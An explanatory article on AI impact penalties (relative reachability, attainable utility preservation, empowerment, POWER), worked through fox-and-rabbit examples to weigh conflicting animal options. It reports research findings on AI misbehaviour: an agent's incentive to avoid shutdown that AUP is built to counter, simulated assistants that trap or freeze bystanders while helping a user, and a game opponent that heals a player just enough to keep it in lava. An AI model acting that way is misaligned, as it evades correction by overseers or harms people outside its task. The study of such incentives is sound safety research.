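# Combining the options of predators, prey, competitors and populations in AI impact penalties

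## Impact penalties and the options of animals

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when the system changes things its task did not require it to change. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers disagree about how to size the penalty. One family of proposals bases it on options, meaning the outcomes an individual could still bring about from its present situation, whether or not it ever does. The more of these outcomes an action closes off, the larger the penalty.

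Most of this work deals with a single artificial agent, or with an agent and a few simulated humans. But a system that manages farmland or water also changes what the animals living there can do. The same kind of penalty might cover them too, but there are two difficulties. First, giving one animal more options often leaves another with fewer. If a fox can get into a field, it has more places to hunt, but the rabbits there have fewer places to feed safely. Second, much of what people want to protect in nature is a population or an ecosystem, which has no common will and therefore no options of its own to measure.

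### Why an incomplete objective calls for a penalty

Suppose a landowner has an AI system run a small estate. The system controls some pumps, a mower and a gate between a wood and a meadow. Its reward is the weight of hay it brings in, and its reward function (the rule that assigns the reward) contains no term for the frogs in the pond. If draining the pond would add half a percent to the harvest, the system has a reason to drain it and none to leave it alone.

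The landowner could add frogs to the reward function, which would solve the problem for frogs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this approach is limited because a designer has to specify both what the system should do and everything it should not do, and the second list has no natural end. They connect this to the frame problem in classical AI, the challenge of stating all the things an action does not change. In practice, designers patch the reward function after each mishap, which is tedious and covers only side effects that somebody foresaw or noticed. This gap in coverage matters a good deal on an estate, where the owner may never find out that the voles have gone.

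*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the system optimises it, and the designers correct it after seeing what went wrong. This works only if the mistakes leave the corrected goal attainable. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken the expensive equipment, or if a landowner remembers the frogs only after the last one has died. The penalty is meant to keep goals attainable even when nobody has written them down yet.

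Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each time step $t$ the system receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the system's action. The term $d$ measures how far the resulting state $s_{t+1}$ deviates from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, for instance the state that would have come about had the system done nothing. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

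Some tasks require irreversible changes, so a designer can't simply forbid them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A robot crossing a room, by contrast, can go around the vase. A penalty can allow the first kind of change and deter the second if it weighs the deviation against what the task gains from it. In a made-up example for the estate, mowing earns 100 units of reward and causes a deviation of 10, while draining the pond earns an extra 0.5 and causes a deviation of 4. Any $\beta$ between 0.125 and 10 then lets the system mow but deters it from draining the pond.

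Real land may not offer such a comfortable range. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes environments that react strongly to whatever the agent does. In these environments, the agent does nothing at most values of $\beta$, and at the low values where it does act, it can cause harmful side effects as well as harmless ones. A meadow looks like such an environment, because each pass of the mower displaces thousands of insects. The deviation measure $d$ has to distinguish the changes that matter from those that do not, so most of the design work is in defining $d$.

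### Relative reachability and AUP

Relative reachability is a penalty on states of the world that have become harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues first defines the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a complete plan for how to act, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that plan takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. When it equals 1, $R$ is just the probability of ever getting to $y$ under the best plan; when it is smaller, slow routes count for less than quick ones. The deviation is then the average loss of reachability over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all states:

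$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\right)$$

If the estate had four possible states, all reachable under the baseline, and draining the pond put two of them permanently out of reach, the deviation would be (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The measure averages over states because a cruder one, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act. Under that cruder measure, an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

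Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward of that kind the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues goal $i$ as well as it can. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the AUP reward is

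$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator puts the result on a common scale, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. For example, if two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 when the agent does nothing, and 7 and 8 when it acts, the changes are 3 and 2 and the denominator is 16. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the paper's experiments, the penalty is about 0.21.

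Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues have in mind an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. Avoiding shutdown would increase the agent's ability to achieve nearly everything, so a penalty on losses alone would let it avoid correction without penalty. They also found that the auxiliary goals could be random. In gridworlds (small simulated worlds laid out in squares), five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour, although the version that learned without a model of its world failed a test involving an off-switch.

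### Whose options these formulas count

Both formulas take a maximum over the acting system's plans. $R(x;y)$ is how easily the system could get the world into state $y$, and $Q_{R_i}$ is how well the system could do at goal $i$. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object that such penalties account only for the agent's own future abilities. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) observe that these penalties measure, from the agent's perspective, what the agent forecloses.

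This is a reasonable choice for Turner and colleagues, who want the system to stay able to pursue a corrected goal, but it does much less to protect a fox's options. Suppose the system closes the gate between the wood and the meadow, and that opening it again would put everything back as it was. Every state that was $n$ steps away is now at most $n+1$ steps away. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, no state loses more than 0.01 of reachability, so the penalty is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with $\gamma_r = 1$ it is zero. The penalty stays this small even if the fox is shut out of the meadow all winter, because the system could have let it in at any time.

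Killing an animal raises the penalty more than confining it does, because the system cannot bring the animal back and so can no longer reach any state in which that animal is alive. A self-directed measure therefore gives animals some protection against death but hardly any against confinement. The protection against death weakens as the system becomes more capable. If a system can restock a pond from a hatchery, it can still reach the state "pond with frogs" after draining the pond, as long as its model of the world does not distinguish between individual frogs.

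Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) make a related point about people in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. An assistant can weaken the influence of a bystander's actions while someone else can still bring about the states the bystander wanted. A reachability measure does not change in that case. If the aim is to protect the options of others, the measure has to track what they can bring about through their own actions.

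Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made this move in 2021. When their acting agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij}) \, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

The first term is the agent's own reward. In the second, $V_j^{(i)}(s')$ is how well individual $i$ can expect to do from the state the agent leaves behind if $j$ describes what $i$ wants, and $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that it does. The numbers $\alpha_i$, which they call caring coefficients, set how much each individual counts. This formula rewards helping as well as not harming. One variant caps the credit at the level of the initial state, so improvements earn nothing extra, and another counts only the individual who ends up worst off. They use "others" broadly to include passive processes such as waterways, and they note that a positive effect for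 one agent may be a negative effect for another.

To use this, the designer needs a list of the goals each individual might have, with a probability for each. Writing that list is manageable in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' test world, where the agents build boxes and bird houses with shared tools, but it is much harder for a vole.

### Empowerment as a measure for beings that state no goals

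Empowerment avoids the list. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, review the measure, which dates from 2005, and define it as the most information that an individual's actions can carry into what it later senses:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A), \qquad I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S|A)$$

$A$ is the action and $S$ is the state the individual senses afterwards. $H(S)$ is an observer's uncertainty about that state, in bits, before learning the action, and $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after learning it. The difference, called mutual information, is how much learning the action reduces the uncertainty. The maximum is over $p(a)$, the probabilities with which the individual might pick each action.

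A rabbit at a fork in a path can turn left, which always brings it to its burrow, or right, which always brings it to a patch of clover. If it picks each turn half the time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about where it will end up and has none after seeing the turn, so the mutual information between turn and destination is 1 bit. If it goes left nine times in ten, the mutual information is only about 0.47 bits. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it is the maximum over all the probabilities with which the rabbit could choose its turns. If a fallen tree diverts the right-hand path to the burrow, both turns lead there and empowerment falls to 0.

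When every action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Four states give 2 bits and eight give 3, so each extra bit means twice as many reachable states.

This calculation is useful for animals because it doesn't require knowing what the rabbit wants. It needs a model of the actions open to the animal, their effects, and what the animal can perceive. Salge and colleagues stress that the same formula applies to any body and any surroundings, from social status among chimpanzees to the sugar concentration around a bacterium. A dead rabbit scores 0 bits, but so does a live one whose every move ends in the same spot.

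Empowerment is still not a measure of what is good for an animal. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolved organisms behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but say that the evidence is not yet conclusive. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure lacks a clear link to the ability to attain goals. This seems a fair objection for animals too, because a route to a bare rock and a route to food add equally to the count.

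### The general penalty, and the gate example

The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also shows that relative reachability and attainable utility are two cases of one template, a weighted sum of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. The sum runs over states in the one case and over auxiliary reward functions in the other. Their template would also accept animals, although they do not use it that way. Letting the sum run over animals $i$, with $O_i(s)$ for the options animal $i$ has in state $s$, gives

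$$D(s;s') = \sum_i w_i \, f\left(O_i(s') - O_i(s)\right)$$

and the system receives its task reward minus $\beta D$. The difference inside $f$ is positive when the animal has lost options relative to the baseline. With $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$ only losses count, as in relative reachability; with $f(x) = |x|$ gains count too, as in AUP.

The formula leaves five choices open. The measure $O_i$ could be empowerment over the next minute, empowerment over a whole season, or some other quantity. The baseline $s'$ determines what counts as a loss, and it could be the land as the system found it or the land as it would be without the system, which differ considerably after a hard winter. The combining rule turns many individuals' gains and losses into one number, and so determines whether the rabbits' gain can make up for the fox's loss. It need not be a sum, as the worst-off variant above shows. The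 weights $w_i$ determine whether a beetle's options matter as much as a fox's. Finally, $i$ can run over individuals, in which case three rabbits contribute three terms, or over species, in which case they contribute one.

A small example lets us try out these choices. One fox and three rabbits live around the gate, which the system can open or close. When the gate is open, the fox can roam both the wood and the meadow, and the rabbits stay near their burrows. When it is closed, the fox can roam only the wood, and the rabbits can use the whole meadow. The figures below are invented for illustration.

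| | Gate open | Gate closed | Effect of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 3 bits | 1 bit | −2 bits |
| Each of three rabbits | 1 bit | 2 bits | +1 bit |

Closing the gate reduces the fox's outcomes from eight to two and raises each rabbit's from two to four. Neither position is best for all four animals. Suppose the open gate is the baseline, every animal has a weight of 1 and only losses count. Closing the gate then produces a deviation of 2, all of it from the fox, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the system loses 1 unit of reward.

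### How far published work goes

The evidence for option-based penalties comes from simulations, mostly gridworlds, and the rest of the work is theory. One simulated environment, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has something like growth, because new patterns keep appearing by chance while an agent builds or removes others. A simple impact penalty made the agent less safe towards the new patterns. The agent destroyed them because this brought the world closer to its initial configuration. An agent managing land under the same penalty would have a reason to pull up seedlings.

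Yang and colleagues ran the nearest experiment on conflicts between individuals. They trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of one simulated user and tracked the effect on a simulated bystander in the same space. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, so an assistant with no aim of harming anyone can quite commonly reduce one party's options while adding to another's. Heitzig and Potham develop the theory furthest. They measure each human's power separately and combine the results in a way that favours the least powerful, but their paper covers only humans and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper. It also proposes an objective for the system to pursue rather than a penalty on side effects.

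*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals, and that this may eventually require an ethical framework covering many species. It gives no rule for weighing them. The trade-offs it names are between humans and other animals, which leaves out conflicts among animals, such as the one between the fox and the rabbits.

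Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no impact penalty designed for animals whose options conflict. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover journals, forums or the wider web, where a proposal could well exist.

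## Measuring one animal's options while others act

In the gate example, each rabbit has 1 bit of empowerment when the gate is open, but this figure cannot be calculated from the rabbit and the meadow alone. Empowerment depends on the probability of each outcome given each action, and when a fox is nearby, those probabilities depend on what the fox does. An animal's options therefore have no definite value without an assumption about how the animals around it behave.

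Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, show how much the assumption about how others act can affect measured empowerment. They simulated a robot that shares a room with a person and shuts down whenever the person comes too close. They mapped the robot's empowerment at each position under two predictions of how the person would walk, and changed nothing else. Under the more accurate prediction, in which the person heads for the upper left, the zone of zero empowerment moved and the contrast between good and bad positions became sharper than under the vague one. When the robot can predict the person's next steps, the person adds less noise to the results of the robot's actions.

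Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the approximation it would compute with an imperfect model of the world. The same distinction applies when an estate system calculates a rabbit's empowerment, because if its model of the fox is wrong, its figure for the rabbit is wrong too.

### A still fox, a fox with habits and a fox that responds

The simplest assumption is that all other animals stay still. The rabbit at the fork can go left to its burrow or right to a patch of clover. If the fox is asleep in the wood, each path always leads to its own destination, so the rabbit's options measure 1 bit.

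Alternatively, the fox might have fixed habits. Suppose it hunts near the fork on some evenings and catches the rabbit with probability $q$ whichever path the rabbit takes. There are now three outcomes: burrow, clover and caught. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, because the message (here the choice of path) either arrives intact or goes missing, and the receiver can tell when it has gone missing. Write $h(q)$ for an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about whether the fox catches the rabbit. Then

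$$H(S) = h(q) + (1-q)\,H(A), \qquad H(S|A) = h(q)$$

Whether the fox strikes does not depend on which path the rabbit takes, so $h(q)$ appears in both terms and cancels, leaving $(1-q)H(A)$. With two paths, $H(A)$ is at most 1 bit, so the rabbit's empowerment is $1-q$ bits, or 0.7 bits if $q = 0.3$. With $m$ paths, it would be $(1-q)\log_2 m$ bits.

This result reveals an assumption behind the gate example. Suppose the rabbits can always go to any of four places in the meadow, which is worth 2 bits, and an open gate lets in a fox that catches a rabbit with probability $q$ wherever it goes. Each rabbit then has $2(1-q)$ bits with the gate open. That is 1 bit, as in the example, if $q = 0.5$, but the full 2 bits if the system assumes that the fox stays still. Closing the gate gives the three rabbits $6q$ bits between them and takes 2 from the fox. If one adds gains and losses, which is only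 one possible rule, closing the gate increases the total when $q$ is above 1/3 and decreases it when $q$ is below, so the system would have to estimate the fox's hunting success rate.

Habits can also change in response to what other animals do. Suppose the fox can guard only one path each evening and catches any rabbit that takes it. If the fox always guards the left path, the rabbit learns to go right, and a fox that notices this will move. They settle only when each chooses between the paths at random with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The fox then catches the rabbit half the time on either path, which leaves 0.5 bits.

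| Assumption about the fox | Left path | Right path | Rabbit's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | burrow | clover | 1 bit |
| Hunts by habit, 30% success on either path | burrow 70%, caught 30% | clover 70%, caught 30% | 0.7 bits |
| Always guards the left path | caught | clover | 1 bit |
| Responds to the rabbit | burrow 50%, caught 50% | clover 50%, caught 50% | 0.5 bits |

Published work often makes the cruder assumption that others act at random. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) describe a computer-controlled opponent they built for a dungeon game, which assumes that the human player picks every available action with equal probability. They regard this as a weakness because the model leaves out the player's wish to survive, so the opponent expects the player to follow it into lava as readily as to stay on safe ground. They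 suggest modelling the player as maximising empowerment instead. Salge and Polani describe a companion character in a similar game that kept out of the player's line of fire, because a player who acts at random might shoot it. The companion was less likely to flee once its designers assumed that the player would never choose an action that killed the companion.

A fox that moves at random will seldom catch anything. If a system models foxes this way, it will overestimate the options of rabbits near a fox that is hunting, probably by a lot.

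The rabbit's options also depend on whether it can tell what the fox is doing. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, studies channels that two agents share, including one in which the result depends only on whether their actions match. If one agent picks at random and the second can't see the choice, the second agent's action carries no information about the result. If the second agent knows the choice, its action carries 1 bit. The same applies to a rabbit and a fox at the fork. The rabbit can decide whether they meet if it can smell which path the fox took, but not if it is upwind of the fox.

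Distance has an effect as well. Capdepuy and colleagues place two agents on a line of tiles, where each can step left, step right or stay, and the two cannot occupy the same tile. Acting independently, the pair can put 3.17 bits into the world when two empty tiles separate them, 2.92 bits with one tile between them and 2.5 bits when they touch. (One controller choosing both moves could do slightly better at close range; that quantity, joint capacity, is a measure for groups.)

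### When death is one of the outcomes

The rabbit has 1 bit whether the fox always guards the left path or sleeps in the wood. But when the fox guards the path, the rabbit can no longer reach its burrow and can choose only between dying and eating clover. If a penalty used this measure, the system could lure the fox to that path permanently, perhaps by leaving food there, without being penalized.

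Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, but this applies to an animal that is already dead. For a live animal, a death it could reach is one more distinguishable outcome and adds to the count like any other. Salge and Polani accept a version of this for an agent that chooses its own actions. Such an agent might prefer a position where it could jump off a cliff, but it would not jump, because an agent broken at the bottom can do very little. An impact penalty lacks this safeguard because it applies to the position in which the system has left the rabbit.

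Looking further ahead makes the error smaller. Suppose the burrow and the clover each lead on to $N$ further distinguishable places, while death leads nowhere. A rabbit with both paths open can reach $2N$ outcomes, and a rabbit with a guarded left path can reach $N+1$. With $N = 1$ both have 1 bit. With $N = 4$ they have 3 bits and 2.32 bits, and with $N = 100$ they have 7.64 and 6.66, so guarding the left path now removes nearly a full bit. But the system then has to predict the fox over a longer time, and its predictions will get worse.

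Guckelsberger and colleagues use another method to make injury count at short range. In their game, the actions of a character with a fraction $\gamma$ of its full health work with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise change nothing. At the fork this gives another erasure channel, so a rabbit with half its health has 0.5 bits. A wound therefore lowers the rabbit's score even if it can still reach every destination, but the method makes no difference to the score of a healthy rabbit beside a guarded path.

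### Letting every animal respond at once

The fork has two animals with two choices each, so its equilibrium is easy to find. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for many agents that move continuously. The method starts from what would happen if no agent acted and calculates how a small push by each agent would change every agent's future state. A "sensor" selects which part of the state counts, such as an agent's heading.

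They then model the group as an interference channel, a model from telecommunications in which several senders each transmit to their own receiver and disturb one another's signals. Each agent's signal is the effect of its actions on its own future state. The effects of the other agents' actions arrive as noise. For a single direction of movement, and in bits, their formula reduces to

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{g_{nn}P_n}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{m \neq n} g_{nm}P_m}\right)$$

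Here $P_n$ is how much agent $n$ varies its actions, $g_{nm}$ is how strongly agent $m$'s actions affect agent $n$, and $\sigma^2$ is the background noise. A neighbour that varies its actions more, or affects the agent more strongly, makes the denominator larger and so reduces the agent's empowerment.

Each agent has a limited budget of variation, which it must divide among the directions it can move in. The standard way to find the best division is water-filling, which treats the budget as water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor. The height of the floor represents the noise in each direction, so the directions with the least noise get the most of the budget.

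For instance, a rabbit with a budget of 4 might face noise of 1 along a hedge and 3 across a field. The water settles at level 4, so the rabbit puts 3 units into moving along the hedge and 1 into crossing the field, which gives it 1.21 bits. A fox then starts patrolling the hedge and adds 4 units of noise there. The rabbit would have 0.55 bits if it kept its old division, but 0.63 if it switched to 1 unit along the hedge and 3 across the field.

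The rabbit's new pattern changes the noise the fox faces, so the fox's best division may change too, and then the rabbit's again. Iterative water-filling repeats these updates, one agent at a time, until no agent's division changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because each agent's division is the best reply to the others. Under certain conditions there is only one equilibrium, and the procedure reaches it from any starting divisions.

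Shah and colleagues tried the method on two pendulums whose tips were linked by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment concerned only its own angle. When each maximised its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to reach the upright position and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together and have high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had when it held the other down. In a separate test, the right-hand agent tried to maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment, and the left-hand agent got upright at strengths where it could not have done so by its own efforts.

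In their other test, Shah and colleagues simulated a flock of 125 agents. Ordinarily, agents in this kind of model turn towards the average heading of their neighbours until the whole flock flies one way. Average empowerment fell as the flock aligned, because each agent lost control over its own heading. When every agent instead maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

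This result is a problem for applying the measure to birds, because a penalty based on control of heading would record a loss whenever starlings flocked, even though they flock without any interference. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner in which agents did form a cohesive, aligned flock when each maximised the number of different views it could reach. Flocking can therefore look like a gain or a loss depending on what the system counts as an animal's state.

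In the flock, one agent's influence on another fell by a factor of about 700 between the nearest band of distances and the next, so a system could probably ignore distant animals when it calculates the options of nearby ones.

The method fits predators and prey less well. It assumes small pushes whose effects add up, and a kill is not a small push. Each agent's sequence of actions within the planning period does not depend on what it sees along the way, so the calculation leaves out a rabbit that spots the fox and turns back. The equilibrium is used only to calculate empowerment. When an agent picks its actual next move, it assumes that all the others do nothing, which again treats the fox as still. The agents also have no aims besides empowerment, whereas a fox hunts because it is hungry.

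### A predator's hold on its prey

The same mathematics can measure how much one animal can do to another. Transfer empowerment is the most information that one individual's actions can carry into another's future state. For a fox $F$ and a rabbit $R$ it is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{F \to R} = \max_{p(a_F)} I(S_R; A_F)$$

Suppose the rabbit takes the left path every evening and the fox can guard that path or stay asleep. The fox's choice decides whether the rabbit gets home, so the fox has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over the rabbit. The fox has 0 bits if a closed gate keeps it in the wood, or if the rabbit always goes right and the fox can reach only the left path. This measure, too, depends on how we assume the other animal behaves.

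A predator can affect its prey without touching it, for example by frightening it away from good grazing. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) defines a version of transfer empowerment that measures how much one agent's action can influence another agent's next action, so it isolates influence on the other's decisions. A system could use this version to measure a fox's influence on rabbits that stay underground because of its scent, even if the fox never catches one.

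But a large influence isn't always a harmful one. A vixen has a great deal of transfer empowerment over her cubs. To separate a predator's hold from a parent's care, the measure needs to be combined with the other animal's own empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues do this in what they call coupled empowerment. Their game opponent chooses actions to maximise

$$\alpha_A\, \mathfrak{E}^{A} + \alpha_P\, \mathfrak{E}^{P} + \alpha_T\, \mathfrak{E}^{T}$$

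where the terms are its own empowerment, the player's empowerment and its transfer empowerment over the player. The default weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the opponent tried to increase its own options, reduce the player's and stay within reach of the player.

With those weights and the ability to shoot, the opponent stayed in its own part of the arena and killed the player if the player entered. When most of the weight was on reducing the player's empowerment, the opponent left its territory and chased the player. An opponent that could both push and heal the player pushed it into lava, then kept healing it just enough to prevent death but not enough to allow escape. This kept the player's options low while preserving the opponent's control over the player.

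These observations come from a few hand-built game levels, without statistics, but the healing case has a direct counterpart on land. A penalty that counted only deaths would not apply if a system kept an animal alive but confined. A penalty based on the animal's own empowerment would, provided the system calculates empowerment over a long enough period for the animal to reach the fence.

### Empowering one party beside another

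A system that helps one species resembles the assistant that Yang and colleagues studied, which serves a user and has no instructions about a bystander. Their definition uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information for the behaviour an individual actually shows, rather than the maximum over possible behaviours. The rabbit that usually turns left has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment and 1 bit of ordinary, or potential, empowerment. According to *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), potential empowerment measures how good a state is, while effective empowerment measures how good a set of policies is from that state.

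Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode, with later steps discounted, and call the total $J_B$. The disempowerment caused by an assistant with policy $\pi$ is then

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference assistant in the same surroundings. In the experiments the reference assistant acted at random. Suppose the bystander has 2 bits at each of three steps beside the reference assistant, and 2, 1 and 1 beside the trained one. Without discounting, $D_B$ is 2 bits. Any value above zero counts as disempowerment.

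Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, while others learned to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. For each of four levels of ability, they generated 100 layouts and counted those in which the bystander ended up disempowered.

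| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the board | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% at the top of the range therefore comes from the goal-inferring assistant, and the highest rate for assistants that maximise empowerment is 56%. The difference between the two objectives is statistically significant only for the assistants that can move any box. The layouts are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the objective. The assistants helped the user at the bystander's expense even when actions that helped both were available. Nothing forced this trade, as it would in a constant-sum game, where the participants' rewards always add up to the same total.

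The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander shut in the corner where it had started, because freeing the bystander never helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant does this because the bystander's movements act as noise that interferes with the user's progress. An assistant that maximises empowerment has less reason to freeze the bystander, since its calculation already assumes that the bystander will move at random.

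The percentages shouldn't be read as rates for real places, because the program that generates the layouts always starts the user in a spot with few exits and puts boxes around it, so an assistant always has something to clear away. The empowerment estimates are also rougher than the definition. The program tries each possible first action for an individual, then moves everyone at random until three steps have passed, and records where the individual ends up. That leaves out what the trained assistant would do during those steps, so a trap counts only once the assistant has begun to close it.

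Some of this applies quite directly to land. Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it chooses harmful trades so much more often than the reference does that the bystander's losses exceed any gains it makes elsewhere. In one of their special cases, the assistant benefits the user by closing a bottleneck, which cuts the bystander off from places it could otherwise reach. This is the gate example, with the rabbits as the user and the fox as the bystander. If the reference would close the gate twice in an episode and the system closes it twelve times, the system makes ten extra closures. If the fox loses at least 2 bits from each, it loses at least 20 bits over the episode, less whatever it gains in other ways.

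To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues weighted both parties equally and say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

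The lower rates for assistants that maximise empowerment are less reassuring when the bystander is a predator. In Disempower-Grid the bystander can get in the user's way but can't injure the user, so an assistant loses little by leaving the bystander free. If a fox catches rabbits 30% of the time at the fork, each rabbit has 0.7 bits of empowerment, and confining the fox raises that to 1 bit. A system that empowers rabbits therefore has a reason to confine the fox, and a stronger one if the fox hunts better. Assuming that the fox wanders at random would weaken this incentive, but only because the system would underestimate the danger to the rabbits.

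## When one animal's gain is another's loss

Confining the fox takes options from one animal and gives them to others, so a penalty that covers them all has to weigh the loss against the gain. One way is to add up every animal's options and check whether the total has fallen, which works if each animal's options are its own. But when two animals want the same thing, each may be able to get it as long as the other behaves as usual, so the total includes it twice.

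### POWER in a contest with a fixed prize

Stavrianos made this precise in a research project, with Alex Turner, one of the developers of AUP, as his mentor. The measure is POWER, the best expected reward an individual could get, averaged over many possible goals. (The capitals mark the technical sense.) For one individual with a set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions,

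$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} r(a)\right]$$

Suppose the rabbit at the fork wants shelter on half its evenings and clover on the other half, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching what it wants. With both paths open, it always succeeds, so its POWER is 1. If a fallen tree diverts the right-hand path so that it also leads to the burrow, the rabbit succeeds only when it wants shelter, and its POWER is 0.5.

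When others act too, the reward from an action depends on what they do. Stavrianos therefore uses a Bayesian game, in which each player $i$ has a type $t_i$ that fixes its goal, all players choose their actions at once, and each player's reward depends on its type and on everyone's actions. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives the probability with which player $i$ picks each action for each type, and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of all the others. Write $f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for the reward that player $i$ can expect from action $a_i$. Then

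$$\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

This is the most that player $i$ could expect if everyone else carried on as before.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the players' rewards always total $c$, then

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \geq c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with one player of one type. Its best action earns at least as much as the average of the actions it really picks, because a maximum is never smaller than an average:

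$$\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) \geq \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \sigma_i}\left[f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Averaging over types turns the left side into the player's POWER and the right side into its actual expected reward, $U_i$, so each player's POWER is at least $U_i$. The rewards add up to $c$ in every outcome, so the $U_i$ also add up to $c$, and summing the inequalities over all players shows that total POWER is at least $c$. The two are equal only if every player is choosing a best action, whatever its type, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

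Subtracting $c$ from both sides shows how large the excess is:

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) - c = \sum_i \left(\text{POWER}(i, \sigma) - U_i\right)$$

Each term on the right is what one player could gain by changing only its own behaviour, so total POWER exceeds the prize by the sum of these possible gains.

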